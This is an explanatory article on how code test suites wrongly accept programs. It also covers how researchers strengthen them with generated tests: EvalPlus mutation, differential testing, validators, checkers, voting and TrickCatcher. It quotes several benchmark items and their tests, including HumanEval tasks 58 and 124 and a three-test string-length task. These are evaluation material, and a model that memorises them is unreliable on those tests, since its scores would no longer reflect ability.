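# Hardening code verifiers with automatically generated tests

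## When does a test suite accept a wrong program?

A code verifier automatically accepts or rejects a computer program. For programs that AI models write, the verifier is usually a test suite, which is a collection of tests plus the code that runs them. Each test has an input and an oracle, which is used to decide whether the program's output on that input is right. The oracle may be a stored answer, a second program that people assume is correct (a reference solution), or a checker, which is a small program that judges outputs when several answers are acceptable. A suite covers only the inputs it contains, so it sometimes accepts a wrong program. Researchers have built tools that add tests automatically, hoping to catch more wrong programs without rejecting correct ones.

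A very small test suite can accept a wrong program. One problem in HumanEval, OpenAI's benchmark of 164 Python problems, asks for a function that returns the length of a string. In a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, that problem has three tests: the empty string must give 0, "x" must give 1 and "asdasnakj" must give 9. A function that returned 0 for the empty string, 1 for any single character and 9 for every longer string would pass all three.

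Benchmarks count a program as correct if it passes every test and as incorrect otherwise (Hort and Moonen, 2025, *Codehacks*). A model's score is the share of tasks on which its program passes. Many training pipelines use the same rule. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model writes several attempts at a task, the attempts that pass earn a reward, and training makes programs like them more likely. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a suite which accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time, so the error does not average out over many attempts as random noise would.

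Three kinds of task recur in this research. HumanEval gives the model a function's name and a short description, and supplies 9.6 tests per task on average. Competitive-programming datasets such as APPS and CodeContests collect problems from contest sites, where a complete program must read input in a fixed format and print the right answer within time and memory limits. SWE-bench takes issues reported on GitHub and asks for a patch, a change to the existing codebase that resolves the issue. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) explains the two kinds of test that suites for bug fixes commonly combine. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail while the bug is present, and PASS_TO_PASS tests check that the rest of the software still works.

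None of these suites can prove that a program is correct. A function on strings or lists has unlimited possible inputs, and a subtly wrong program may fail only on inputs that a suite doesn't include.

### A bug in HumanEval's task 58

Task 58 asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) show a ChatGPT solution with an error in its last line. The program correctly finds and sorts the common elements. Its return statement then passes the sorted list through a set, Python's type for unordered collections without duplicates, so the sorted order is lost.

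The table shows three of HumanEval's original inputs, followed by one that Liu and colleagues added.

| Input lists | Right answer | The program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| [4,3,2,8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5,3,2,8] and [3,2] | [2,3] | [2,3] |
| [4,3,2,8] and [3,2,4] | [2,3,4] | [2,3,4] |
| [6,8,1] and [6,8,1] (added) | [1,6,8] | [8,1,6] |

The program gets the original inputs right because of how standard Python stores small sets. josh.r (2019) explained on Python's bug tracker that the hash code of a small whole number, which determines where the number is stored, is usually the number itself. A small set has eight slots, and each number goes into the slot given by its remainder on division by 8. Python then reads the slots from first to last. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4, so they come out in sorted order. The number 8 goes into slot 0, so it comes out before 1 and 6, and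 the result is not sorted. Other versions of Python could order the same set differently.

Thousands of extra tests with common elements drawn only from 0 to 7 would also miss the bug, since each of those numbers is its own remainder. Including numbers outside that range mattered more than adding tests. Liu and colleagues obtained such inputs automatically by altering valid inputs that ChatGPT had proposed.

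Software engineers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Coverage would not have revealed the error here, because the tests run the faulty return statement every time. This seems to be typical. Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, collected wrong programs that a programming-contest site had accepted, and found that the site's tests had executed every line in 88.2% of them. In 78.9%, the tests had also taken every branch, meaning both outcomes of every decision in the code.

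### Counting the mistakes

A test suite produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong program and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from major programming contests, treats the whole suite as a binary classifier, a procedure that sorts programs into correct and incorrect with measurable error rates.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, write one program for each of the 164 HumanEval tasks. Of these programs, 145 (88.4%) passed the original tests, and 125 (76.2%) passed an augmented suite that kept those tests and added many more. If we assume for now that the augmented suite is right about every program, the original suite's verdicts break down as follows.

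| | Original suite accepts | Original suite rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 125 (true positives) | 0 (false negatives) | 125 |
| Wrong program | 20 (false positives) | 19 (true negatives) | 39 |
| Total | 145 | 19 | 164 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts: 125 of 125, or 100%.
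- The true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that the suite rejects: 19 of 39, or 49%.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts: 20 of 39, or 51%. It equals one minus the true negative rate.
- Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct: 125 of 145, or 86%.

Recall is perfect only because of the assumption. The augmented suite includes the original tests, so a program that the original suite rejects cannot count as correct in this table.

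The same 20 programs can therefore appear as a drop of 12.2 percentage points in GPT-4's score, as 14% of the accepted programs, or as about half of the wrong ones. All three figures are accurate, and a reader who meets one of them without its denominator could come away with quite different impressions of HumanEval. (Liu and colleagues' own text gives the relative drop as 13.1%, although the scores in their table work out to 13.8%.)

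Papers use the phrase "false positive rate" for different quantities. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, reported rates of 30% for HumanEval and 60% for APPS. They took 50 problems from each dataset for which one of their models had produced an accepted program, and read one accepted program per problem. Their rate is the fraction of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) instead defines the rate as the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass all tests, and gives a mean of 8.27% for a sample of problems before generated tests were added. Because the definitions differ, the 8.27% and 60% figures don't show that one suite is seven times as strict as the other.

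Precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, depends on the model as well as on the suite. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If a strong model writes 100 programs and 80 are correct, the suite accepts those 80 and 2 wrong ones, so about 2% of accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model gets only 10 out of 100 right, the same suite accepts those 10 and 9 wrong ones, so 47% of accepted programs are wrong. Li and colleagues used a fairly small model and drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem on APPS, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass and partly explains their high figures.

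The true negative rate depends on which wrong programs the researchers collected. AetherCode reports true positive and true negative rates of 100% on more than 30,000 human-written solutions. But its 67 experts wrote tests aimed specifically at the wrong solutions in that collection, so the perfect score may not carry over to new mistakes. AetherCode acknowledges part of this problem. It did not consider a perfect score sufficient for tasks with fewer than 50 collected wrong solutions, and it had experienced problem-setters audit the tests for every task.

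Some studies count tasks instead of programs. An audit by Rajan (2026), cited by Zhang, covered two collections of repository tasks, one of them a human-screened version of SWE-bench. It found that the tests for between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. This figure doesn't measure how often a model would submit such a solution. Studies also use different names for the errors. Hort and Moonen call a wrong program that passes a "false negative", which makes sense if the suite is seen as a detector that missed a bug.

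### Establishing whether a program is correct

Calculating any of these rates requires a verdict on each program from a source other than the suite being examined. In the GPT-4 example, that source was the augmented suite, which we assumed to be correct. In practice, researchers use an online contest judge, human inspection, or a stronger test suite.

An online judge marks submissions on a contest site such as Codeforces or AtCoder. For each test, it checks that the program ran without errors, stayed within the problem's resource limits and produced output that obeys the problem's rules (*A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications*, 2017). Experienced problem-setters write the tests, and contestants cannot see them during the contest. This makes the verdicts much more reliable than those based on a few handwritten examples, but some are still wrong. *Who Judges the Judge* examined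 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems and found at least one wrong solution for 43.4% of the problems.

In a more recent audit, *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write tests to break faulty programs. The agents saw the problem statement and one reference solution, but not the submissions under audit. Across 106 AtCoder problems, one agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs among the 20,375 that the judge had accepted (2.9%). Combining five agents raised the count to 906 (4.4%), and the true number could be higher. Contestants also find such programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) draws on 1,046 submissions to the Universal Online Judge that passed the standard tests but were later "hacked", meaning that another user found an input that broke them.

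An error rate of a few percent among the programs the judge accepts probably does little harm when the suite under study is as loose as the one in APPS, but it is a serious problem when the suite is nearly as good as the judge. If such a suite rejects a program that the judge accepted, either verdict may be wrong, and a researcher who always trusts the judge will record some correct rejections as false negatives.

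Contest judges also reject programs that compute the right answer too slowly. Li and colleagues counted these cases separately. In APPS, 60% of the accepted programs they read were wrong, and 70% were either wrong or too slow. Xie and colleagues left time-limit failures out of their bug counts, reasoning that nobody can recover what the problem-setter intended for a slow solution. Two studies can therefore disagree about the same program without either having made a mistake. Codeforces is also hard to use for large experiments because, as AetherCode notes, it forbids automated crawling of its judging interface and limits how often users may submit.

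Human inspection does not depend on a particular set of inputs. Precise Debugging Benchmark, for example, asked annotators with more than five years of Python experience to check 100 patches that had passed their tests. Inspection is slow, so samples stay small. Li and colleagues found a rate of 30% in 50 programs for HumanEval, which is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 44%. Reviewers also miss errors. The faulty solution to task 58 looks correct at first glance, as Liu and colleagues remark, and a reader has to know something about Python sets to notice the fault.

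An audit can also mark acceptable code as wrong. Zhang studied programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks with about three tests each, but failed a larger set of automatically generated tests. In a first hand-audit of 24 such programs, 8 of the verdicts depended on peculiarities of the test suites. In a second sample, a re-check overturned the verdicts on 6 of 20 programs that the audit had labelled as verified wrong. Zhang then stopped sampling and classified all 2,821 cases under written rules.

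A stronger test suite is the easiest of the three sources to apply at scale, since a computer can run it on any number of programs. But its verdicts depend on the quality of its inputs and expected answers. Reference solutions can have bugs, and Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164. Xie and colleagues had a similar problem in their AtCoder audit, even though they took the expected answer from agreement among eight accepted solutions. They withdrew 125 of 729 reproducible failures, nearly all of them on a single problem, after a wider vote went against the expected answer. They dropped another 15 as harmless differences in decimal rounding, which left the 589.

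Zhang's full classification is the clearest evidence that an extra rejection is not always a caught bug. Of the 2,821 programs that passed the original MBPP tests and failed the generated ones, 47.57% were verifiably wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Many of the others failed because of a defect in the generated tests, such as an input the task does not allow. The percentage may not hold for GPT-4 on HumanEval, because the programs came from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters while it was being trained, and a few tasks contributed many of the cases.

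The GPT-4 table assumes that the augmented suite's verdicts are all correct. If only 10 of its 20 extra rejections were right, false positives would make up 7% of the programs the original suite accepted instead of 14%, and about a third of the wrong programs instead of half. The original suite may also have accepted more than 20 wrong programs, because some of the 125 that passed the augmented suite may contain bugs that its inputs do not trigger.

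## How is a new input graded when nobody has written its answer?

A computer can generate thousands of new inputs for a programming task within minutes, but an input can't serve as a test until there is a way to tell which output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call this the test oracle problem, the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be wrong. They trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978, and judge that researchers have made much more progress on generating inputs than on checking outputs.

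The augmented version of HumanEval has about 764 tests per task, or roughly 125,000 in total, which is too many to answer by hand. A few failures can be detected without a stored answer, since a program that crashes on a legitimate input is wrong regardless of the correct output. But most wrong programs finish normally and print something plausible.

Barr and colleagues define two properties of an ideal oracle. A sound oracle accepts only correct behaviour, and a complete oracle accepts all correct behaviour. In grading, an unsound oracle causes false positives and an incomplete one causes false negatives. In general no oracle has both properties, so any automatic method risks at least one of these errors.

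### Comparing two programs

Differential testing needs no written answer. The tester runs the same input through two or more programs that should behave alike, and treats a difference in output as evidence of a bug. McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital used the method on compilers. They randomly generated C programs, put each one through several C compilers, and suspected any compiler whose result differed from the rest. The method uses computer time instead of human effort, because a person looks only at the few tests that produce a difference.

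EvalPlus, the tool that Liu and colleagues built to strengthen HumanEval, compares each program with the task's reference solution. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a new input, mostly by altering an existing one.
2. Discard the input if it breaks the task's rules.
3. Run the reference solution on it and take the output as the expected answer.
4. Run the program under examination on the same input.
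5. Compare the two outputs, and reject the program if they differ on any input.

EvalPlus caught the sorting bug in task 58 this way. Four HumanEval tasks already used a simple form of this method, with more than 100 random inputs each.

In McKeeman's use of the method at Digital, a tester examined each difference before blaming the compiler. But when a test suite grades programs, a difference leads directly to a rejection, and nobody checks whether the fault lies in the reference, the input or the comparison, though it can lie in any of them.

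### The faulty reference in task 124

Task 124 asks for a function that decides whether a date is valid. The reference solution supplied with HumanEval returns False, meaning "not valid", if this condition holds:

`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

Its author evidently meant that April, June, September and November have no day below 1 or above 30. But "and" binds tighter than "or" in Python, just as multiplication binds tighter than addition in arithmetic. Python therefore reads the condition like this:

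`(month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1) or (day > 30)`

For the date 12-31-1999, the first bracket is false because 12 is not in the list, but the second is true because 31 is greater than 30. The whole condition is therefore true, and the function rejects the date as invalid. The second bracket doesn't check the month, so the function rejects the 31st of every month. Brackets around the two conditions on the day would have prevented the error.

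None of HumanEval's original inputs exposed this bug, so it did little harm while the benchmark used only those inputs. It becomes harmful when a tool takes the expected answers for new inputs from the reference solution. The date 12-31-1999 then becomes a test with the expected answer False, which every correct program fails and a program with the same misplaced logic passes.

This is one of the 18 faulty references that Liu and colleagues found, about 11% of HumanEval's total. Ten had errors of logic like this one, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow for inputs of reasonable size. To find them, the researchers applied differential testing to the references: they wrote their own version of every reference solution and compared it with the original. They then used the new versions for grading. This comparison misses any error that both versions share,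 which could happen if the person rewriting a solution misread the task in the same way as the original author.

### Inputs that the task doesn't allow

Suppose a task is to sum the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is guaranteed to be positive. One correct program adds the numbers in a loop, and another uses the formula n(n+1)/2. They agree on every positive n. If a generator produces n = −3, the loop never starts and the first program returns 0, while the formula gives 3. The outputs differ, but neither program has a bug, because the task doesn't define an answer for negative n.

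Compiler testers ran into such differences too. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two compilers may disagree while both obey the standard. When compilers disagreed on a test, McKeeman's system regenerated the test with a check around each arithmetic operation, ran it again, and discarded it if a check failed.

EvalPlus checks inputs beforehand with input contracts. A contract is a condition written as code, such as `assert n > 0`, which stops the program if the condition is false. EvalPlus drops any generated input that violates the contract. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. If they forgot a condition, invalid inputs can get through. Zhang's audit of generated tests for MBPP found inputs that the tasks did not allow, which suggests that this happens in practice.

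Handwritten contracts are impractical for very large datasets. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe HardTests, a collection of 26,600 programming contest problems. For each problem, they had the language model GPT-4o write a validator, a program that checks inputs against the constraints in the problem statement. Some validators take thought to write. In an example from their instructions, a contestant receives sticks that cannot form a polygon and must add one more so that they can. The validator has to check the number of sticks and their lengths, and also that the longest stick is at least as long as all the others together, since otherwise the sticks could already form a polygon.

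The same instructions let the model leave out a check that would take too long to run or make the code too complex. In one example, the contestant gets a list of sums and must find the hidden ordering of numbers that produced it. Checking that such an ordering exists would require solving the problem, so the validator checks only the list's size and relies on the generator for the rest. This is a reasonable compromise, but an invalid input can still pass the validator.

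### Problems with several right answers

The last of the three weak points is the comparison. If a problem asks for any route through a maze, two correct programs may print different routes. An exact comparison with the reference solution's route would reject at least one of them.

Such problems need a checker. GPT-4o wrote one for each of the 25.4% of problems in HardTests that required it. He and colleagues gave the model several examples to follow:

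- If the order of a list doesn't matter, the checker sorts both lists and then compares them.
- If the task is to give directions to the undirected links of a network without creating a loop, the checker tests whether every link in the answer belongs to the input and whether the result is free of loops.
- If the task is to find two numbers within a range, one divisible by the other, the checker tests those conditions and ignores the reference answer altogether.

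A quarter is probably about right for contest problems. The developers of CodeContests, the dataset behind DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, found a similar share among their validation problems by a different method, which was to look for problems on which correct human solutions printed different outputs. For these problems, they accepted only the most common human output instead of writing checkers, and acknowledged that this could understate a model's ability. Accepting any output a human solution had produced would have rejected fewer correct programs, but they found that it let through significantly more wrong ones.

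A checker is also a program and can contain bugs. If the network checker tested for loops but did not compare the links with the input, a program could pass by printing a small, made-up network without loops. If the model does not identify a problem as having several correct answers, the exact comparison stays in place, and correct programs that print a different answer fail.

### Requiring several references to agree

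Contest sites hold many accepted solutions to the same problem, so dataset builders can compare several instead of trusting one. The CodeContests developers ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 produced the same output. He et al. take up to eight human-written solutions per problem, look for two whose outputs match on more than 90% of the generated inputs, and use the matching outputs as the expected answers. For problems with several right answers, the checker determines whether two outputs match.

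The 30-solution rule guards well against an isolated mistake, but it can discard useful tests. Suppose that 2.9% of accepted solutions are wrong, the share that one agent exposed in the AtCoder audit by Xie and colleagues, and that the faults are spread evenly across problems. A set of 30 accepted solutions would then contain at least one wrong program about 59% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because real faults cluster on certain problems. When a set does contain a wrong program, that program disagrees with the others on the inputs that reveal its bug, so the rule discards those inputs. The HardTests rule keeps more inputs but relies on just two programs.

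Neither rule establishes that an input is valid, so the dataset still needs a validator. In the summation example, 30 programs that use a loop would all return 0 for n = −3. The input would pass the filter, and the test would then reject a correct program that uses the formula.

Agreement doesn't establish that the answer is right either, because programmers make the same mistakes. Engineers of critical systems encountered this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program independently and the system uses the output that most versions produce. The approach is attractive if the versions fail independently, because two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on only one in a million.

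In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million simulated inputs. The versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Comparing outputs still exposes programs that fail together if they print different wrong answers, but that can't happen when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", as in the date task.

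### Voting when there is no reference

Some tasks have no trusted solution, but several programs written for the same task can serve as a check on one another. Language models have made it easy to write many such programs, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software engineering blog post, reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions of a program again.

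Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, use a vote to choose the best of several candidate programs. They run all the programs on each input and group those with the same output. Every program in the largest group gets one point, with ties allowed. The program with the most points after all the inputs wins. The following invented example has five programs and two inputs.

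| | A | B | C | D | E | Programs that get a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on input 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | all |
| Output on input 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 | A and B |

Programs A and B win with two points each, although they are a minority of the five. If they are correct, the vote has worked, because correct programs agree and the wrong ones here failed in different ways. But if C, D and E had shared a bug and all printed 2, the vote would have chosen one of them. Input 1, like most random inputs, had no effect on the outcome. The quality of a vote therefore depends heavily on finding inputs for which the programs give different outputs.

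#### TrickCatcher

A vote among similar programs is especially risky because they may all have inherited the same mistake. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TrickCatcher, a tool designed with this problem in mind. TrickCatcher checks for bugs in programs that have passed an existing test suite.

TrickCatcher shows a language model the program and the task description, and asks it to repair any bug it finds. It repeats this to obtain several variants, and drops those that fail the existing tests. The model also writes an input generator. TrickCatcher then runs the original program and the remaining variants on each generated input. If all the outputs match, it discards the input. Otherwise, it takes the most common output among the variants that disagree with the original as the expected answer.

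One program in the study had to decide whether three numbers were 5, 5 and 7 in some order. It checked only whether they added up to 17, so it wrongly answered "yes" to 5, 4 and 8. Suppose the model produced four variants of this program and three of them kept the faulty check. A majority vote would confirm the wrong answer, while TrickCatcher would adopt the fourth variant's "no".

The researchers tried this on 366 human-written programs and 151 AI-generated ones, all with known bugs that the original tests had missed. They compared it with an adapted version of Differential Prompting. In that earlier method, the model writes new programs and inputs from the task description alone, and a majority vote supplies the answers. Both methods used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model by current standards. The table gives the results with ten generated programs. Precision and recall here describe tests,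 not programs as in the earlier GPT-4 example. Precision is the share of alarms in which the input was valid and the expected answer right. For recall, an input that raises no alarm on a buggy program counts as a miss, so a recall of 29% does not mean that the method caught 29% of the programs.

| Programs under test | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 human-written, C++ | TrickCatcher | 69.6% | 29.4% |
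| | Differential Prompting, adapted | 60.8% | 15.5% |
| 115 human-written, Python | TrickCatcher | 77.8% | 29.1% |
| | Differential Prompting, adapted | 70.3% | 23.2% |
| 151 AI-generated, Python | TrickCatcher | 83.1% | 37.1% |
| | Differential Prompting, adapted | 90.4% | 22.3% |

TrickCatcher exposed bugs more often in all three groups, though on the AI-generated programs a larger share of its alarms was false. Asking the model directly for a complete test, with both input and expected output, produced alarms that were correct less than 9% of the time in every group.

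Much of TrickCatcher's precision came from the input generator. When the model wrote inputs directly, 40.1% were invalid, and using direct inputs in an otherwise unchanged TrickCatcher lowered its precision on the C++ programs from about 70% to 47%. In a simpler version of the system, replacing the majority vote with TrickCatcher's unusual voting rule raised precision from 48% to 59% and recall from 16% to 22%. Of the variants that supplied a right answer for the human-written programs, 23.2% gave a wrong output on some other input.

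The rule has a serious drawback for grading, because a single mistaken variant can raise an alarm against a correct program. On correct solutions to the Python tasks from EvalPlus, with 100 generated inputs each, TrickCatcher raised an average of 2.57 false alarms per program with two variants and 5.00 with ten. All of them came from wrong expected answers rather than invalid inputs. The adapted Differential Prompting did worse, with more than 26 false alarms per program from invalid inputs alone. It is unclear from TrickCatcher's averages whether its false alarms fell on many correct programs or a few, but a grading suite rejects a program that fails even one test, so one false alarm is enough to reject a correct program. TrickCatcher therefore seems better suited to suggesting possible bugs to a human reviewer than to issuing verdicts by itself. With DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, its precision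 on the buggy AI-generated programs rose to 90.4% and its recall to 44.0%.

#### Searching for a disagreement

Ma and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) that voting with 16 of the benchmark's own inputs chose better programs than voting with 64 random ones. They therefore trained a language model, which they call an agentic verifier, to look for inputs on which two programs give different outputs.

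The verifier receives a problem and two attempted solutions. It can run both programs, study their output and test ideas over several rounds before writing an input generator. During reinforcement learning, it earned a reward of 1 if the generated input was valid and the outputs differed, 0 if the outputs were the same, and −1 if the input was invalid. This reward could be computed without knowing the correct answer. The penalty discouraged invalid inputs, which can easily make two programs disagree. Validators written by a language model determined which inputs were valid.

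Ma and colleagues then had a larger model, Qwen3-235B, write 64 programs for each problem and picked one by a vote that used up to 512 inputs. The table shows how often the chosen program passed each benchmark's tests.

| Benchmark | One program at random | Vote on random inputs | Vote on the verifier's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 75.4% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
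| OJBench | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| ICPC-Eval | 23.6% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| CodeForces | 39.7% | 45.4% | 50.9% |

The verifier's inputs gave the best result on every benchmark, but more than half of each improvement over a random choice came from voting itself, and the trained search added between 1.5 and 5.5 percentage points. These figures measure how well a vote selects one program from many, not whether it could reliably accept or reject a single program, since a vote produces a winner even if all 64 programs are wrong.

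The search also found two programs that a benchmark had accepted as correct but that gave different outputs for the same input. In the problem, a player repeatedly removes two neighbouring numbers from a row and scores the difference between them, and the program must find the highest possible total. For the row 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one program returned 159 and the other 167.

If the input is valid and the problem has only one right answer, this disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong. It doesn't show which one, and both could be. Here the row is short enough to check by hand. Removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 scores 21 + 61 + 77 = 159. No higher score is possible. One number must remain at the end, and the numbers on each side of it must pair off among themselves, so it must be the first, third, fifth or seventh in the row. The score from each side cannot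 exceed the sum of the larger half of its numbers minus the sum of the smaller half. This limits the total to 157, 99, 122 and 159 in the four cases, so the program that answered 167 is wrong. Ma and colleagues traced its error to a shortcut that ignored which numbers were still neighbours.

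## What does mutating existing inputs catch?

Training a model to search for revealing inputs, as Ma and colleagues did, takes a lot of computing power. Making small random changes to a task's existing inputs produces new ones with much less. This is a form of fuzzing, which means automatically generating many test inputs and running a program on them to see whether it behaves incorrectly. The simplest fuzzers send a program random bytes, which it usually rejects at once because they aren't in the required format. Mutation starts from a valid input, so the altered copy is more likely to be valid.

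Other fuzzers also track which parts of a program each input reaches, and a related technique solves equations to find an input that reaches a particular line. Liu and colleagues considered the traditional techniques unsuitable on their own for arbitrary Python tasks because they don't produce inputs that make sense for the task. Dataset builders have mostly mutated inputs either by changing their text without regard to its meaning or by changing them according to their data types.

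### Random changes to contest inputs

Li and colleagues, who developed AlphaCode, needed more tests for their CodeContests dataset because Codeforces doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full. Without generated tests, the dataset had an average of 12.4 tests per problem. They added more by flipping bits in binary inputs, randomly raising or lowering whole numbers, and swapping or changing characters in strings.

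In "Backspace", one of the Codeforces problems they discuss, such changes can produce either valid or invalid input. The program receives pairs of words and must decide whether someone could produce the second word by typing the first and pressing backspace in place of some of its letters. The first line of the input gives the number of pairs. In the sample input, this number is 4 and the first pair is "ababa" and "ba". Swapping the first two letters of "ababa" gives "baaba", which makes a valid new test. But raising the 4 to 5 makes the input invalid, because the program will try to read a fifth pair that isn't there.

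Li and colleagues filtered the mutated inputs with the 30-solution rule and stopped at 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. Validation and test problems had an average of about 190 generated tests each, and training problems had 79.

To measure the effect, they read one accepted program for each of 50 solved problems, as they did for HumanEval and APPS. This time the model had up to a million attempts per problem. The table converts their percentages into numbers of programs.

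| | Original tests | With generated tests and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Average tests per problem | 12.4 | 203.7 |
| Wrong output on some input | 31 of 50 (62%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Right output, but too slow | 13 of 50 (26%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Right and fast enough | 6 of 50 (12%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |

The 62% and 4%, which Li and colleagues call false positive rates, are again shares of accepted programs. The drop is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. The 4% is imprecise, since 2 programs out of 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

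Mutation also doesn't account for all of the improvement. Li and colleagues kept only validation and test problems with at least five hidden or generated tests that led to at least two different outputs. Without this filter, a program that always printed "YES" could have solved some problems. Because the comparison combines the new tests with this filter, the two rates don't show how much each contributed.

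The new tests were much less effective against slow programs. After the additions, 46% of the accepted programs were still either wrong or too slow, and nearly all of these were slow. This is expected, because changing a letter or adding 1 to a number hardly affects an input's length, and a slow program usually fails only on a very long input. The long tests were also the ones that Codeforces had not displayed in full.

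### Changes that follow the data type

EvalPlus, the tool that Liu and colleagues built for HumanEval, uses type-aware mutation. It alters each part of an input without changing that part's data type, so a list of numbers remains a list of numbers. This is fairly easy with HumanEval because its tests pass Python values directly to a function. A list doesn't need a separate line stating its length, so the error in the "Backspace" example can't occur.

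EvalPlus generates inputs for a task as follows:

1. Show ChatGPT the reference solution and a few of the task's existing inputs, and ask for new inputs that are difficult, complex or unusual. Three prompts of this kind give about 30 inputs per task.
2. Put these inputs and the original ones into a pool.
3. Pick an input from the pool at random and mutate it.
4. Add the result to the pool if it satisfies the task's contract, and discard it otherwise.
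5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, aiming for 1,000 new inputs within an hour.

EvalPlus starts from inputs written by ChatGPT, known as seeds, because random changes rarely produce inputs that satisfy a complicated condition. If a task accepts only palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, then almost any change to "racecar" makes it invalid. ChatGPT can write valid palindromes, but calling it thousands of times would be slow and expensive. EvalPlus therefore has ChatGPT write a few good seeds, then mutates them to produce many more inputs.

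The rule for each data type is simple.

| Data type | Mutation |
|---|---|
| Whole number or decimal | Add or subtract 1 |
| True/false value | Choose true or false at random |
| None (Python's empty value) | Leave unchanged |
| String | Remove a piece, repeat a piece, or replace a piece with a mutated version |
| List | Remove or repeat a random item, or insert or substitute a mutated item |
| Tuple (a fixed list) or set | Convert to a list, mutate it, and convert it back |
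| Dictionary (keys with values) | Remove an entry, mutate an entry's value, or insert an entry with a mutated key and value |

The rules apply recursively. To mutate a list of strings, EvalPlus may pick one string, apply the string rule to it and put the result back. Changes also accumulate, because each valid result joins the pool and may be mutated again. After enough rounds, mutation can reach cases that programmers often forget, such as zero, negative numbers and empty lists, even though a number moves by only 1 at a time and a list loses its items one by one.

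EvalPlus also collects fragments of data from earlier inputs and reuses them in new ones. Liu and colleagues added this to help mutated inputs satisfy subtle conditions, but it can also help expose bugs. For example, ChatGPT's faulty solution to task 58 finds the common elements of two lists but then loses their sorted order. One of HumanEval's original inputs for this task is [5,3,2,8] and [3,2]. The table shows how the program behaves after several possible changes to the second list.

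| Change | Second list | Right answer | The program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [3,2] | [2,3] | [2,3] |
| Repeat the 3 | [3,2,3] | [2,3] | [2,3] |
| Replace the 3 with 4 | [4,2] | [2] | [2] |
| Insert a 5 | [3,2,5] | [2,3,5] | [2,3,5] |
| Insert an 8 | [3,2,8] | [2,3,8] | [8,2,3] |

Only the last change exposes the bug, because Python stores the 8 in the first slot of the set, ahead of the 2 and the 3. EvalPlus can insert an 8 because the number already appears in the first list and can be reused. The ordinary rule for lists would not do this in one step, because it inserts a mutated copy of an existing item, and a 3 or a 2 can only become 4, 2, 3 or 1. Reaching 8 from 3 would take five increases in a row. The other four inputs in the table don't expose the bug, which is why the method relies on generating so many.

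HumanEval+, the strengthened benchmark, raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764 and the median from 7 to 982.5. The average is lower than the median because some tasks gained far fewer tests than others, and the smallest suite has 12. Some of these suites may be small because their tasks have few possible valid inputs. Liu and colleagues later found that about 16 well-chosen tests per task gave nearly the same scores as the full suites.

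### Scores on HumanEval+

In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared 26 models on the original benchmark and on HumanEval+. They first used greedy decoding, in which a model always chooses the most likely next piece of text and so writes one fixed program per task. Models scored up to 23.1% lower on HumanEval+, relative to their original scores. InCoder-6.7B, a weak model, had the largest drop, from 15.9% to 12.2%.

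They also estimated how often at least one program in 100 attempts would pass. The largest relative fall in this measure was 28.9%, but the better models' scores fell much less. ChatGPT's went from 94.0% to 91.1%, presumably because at least one of its 100 programs for most tasks really was correct. A weak model may pass a task in 100 attempts only because the tests fail to catch a wrong program.

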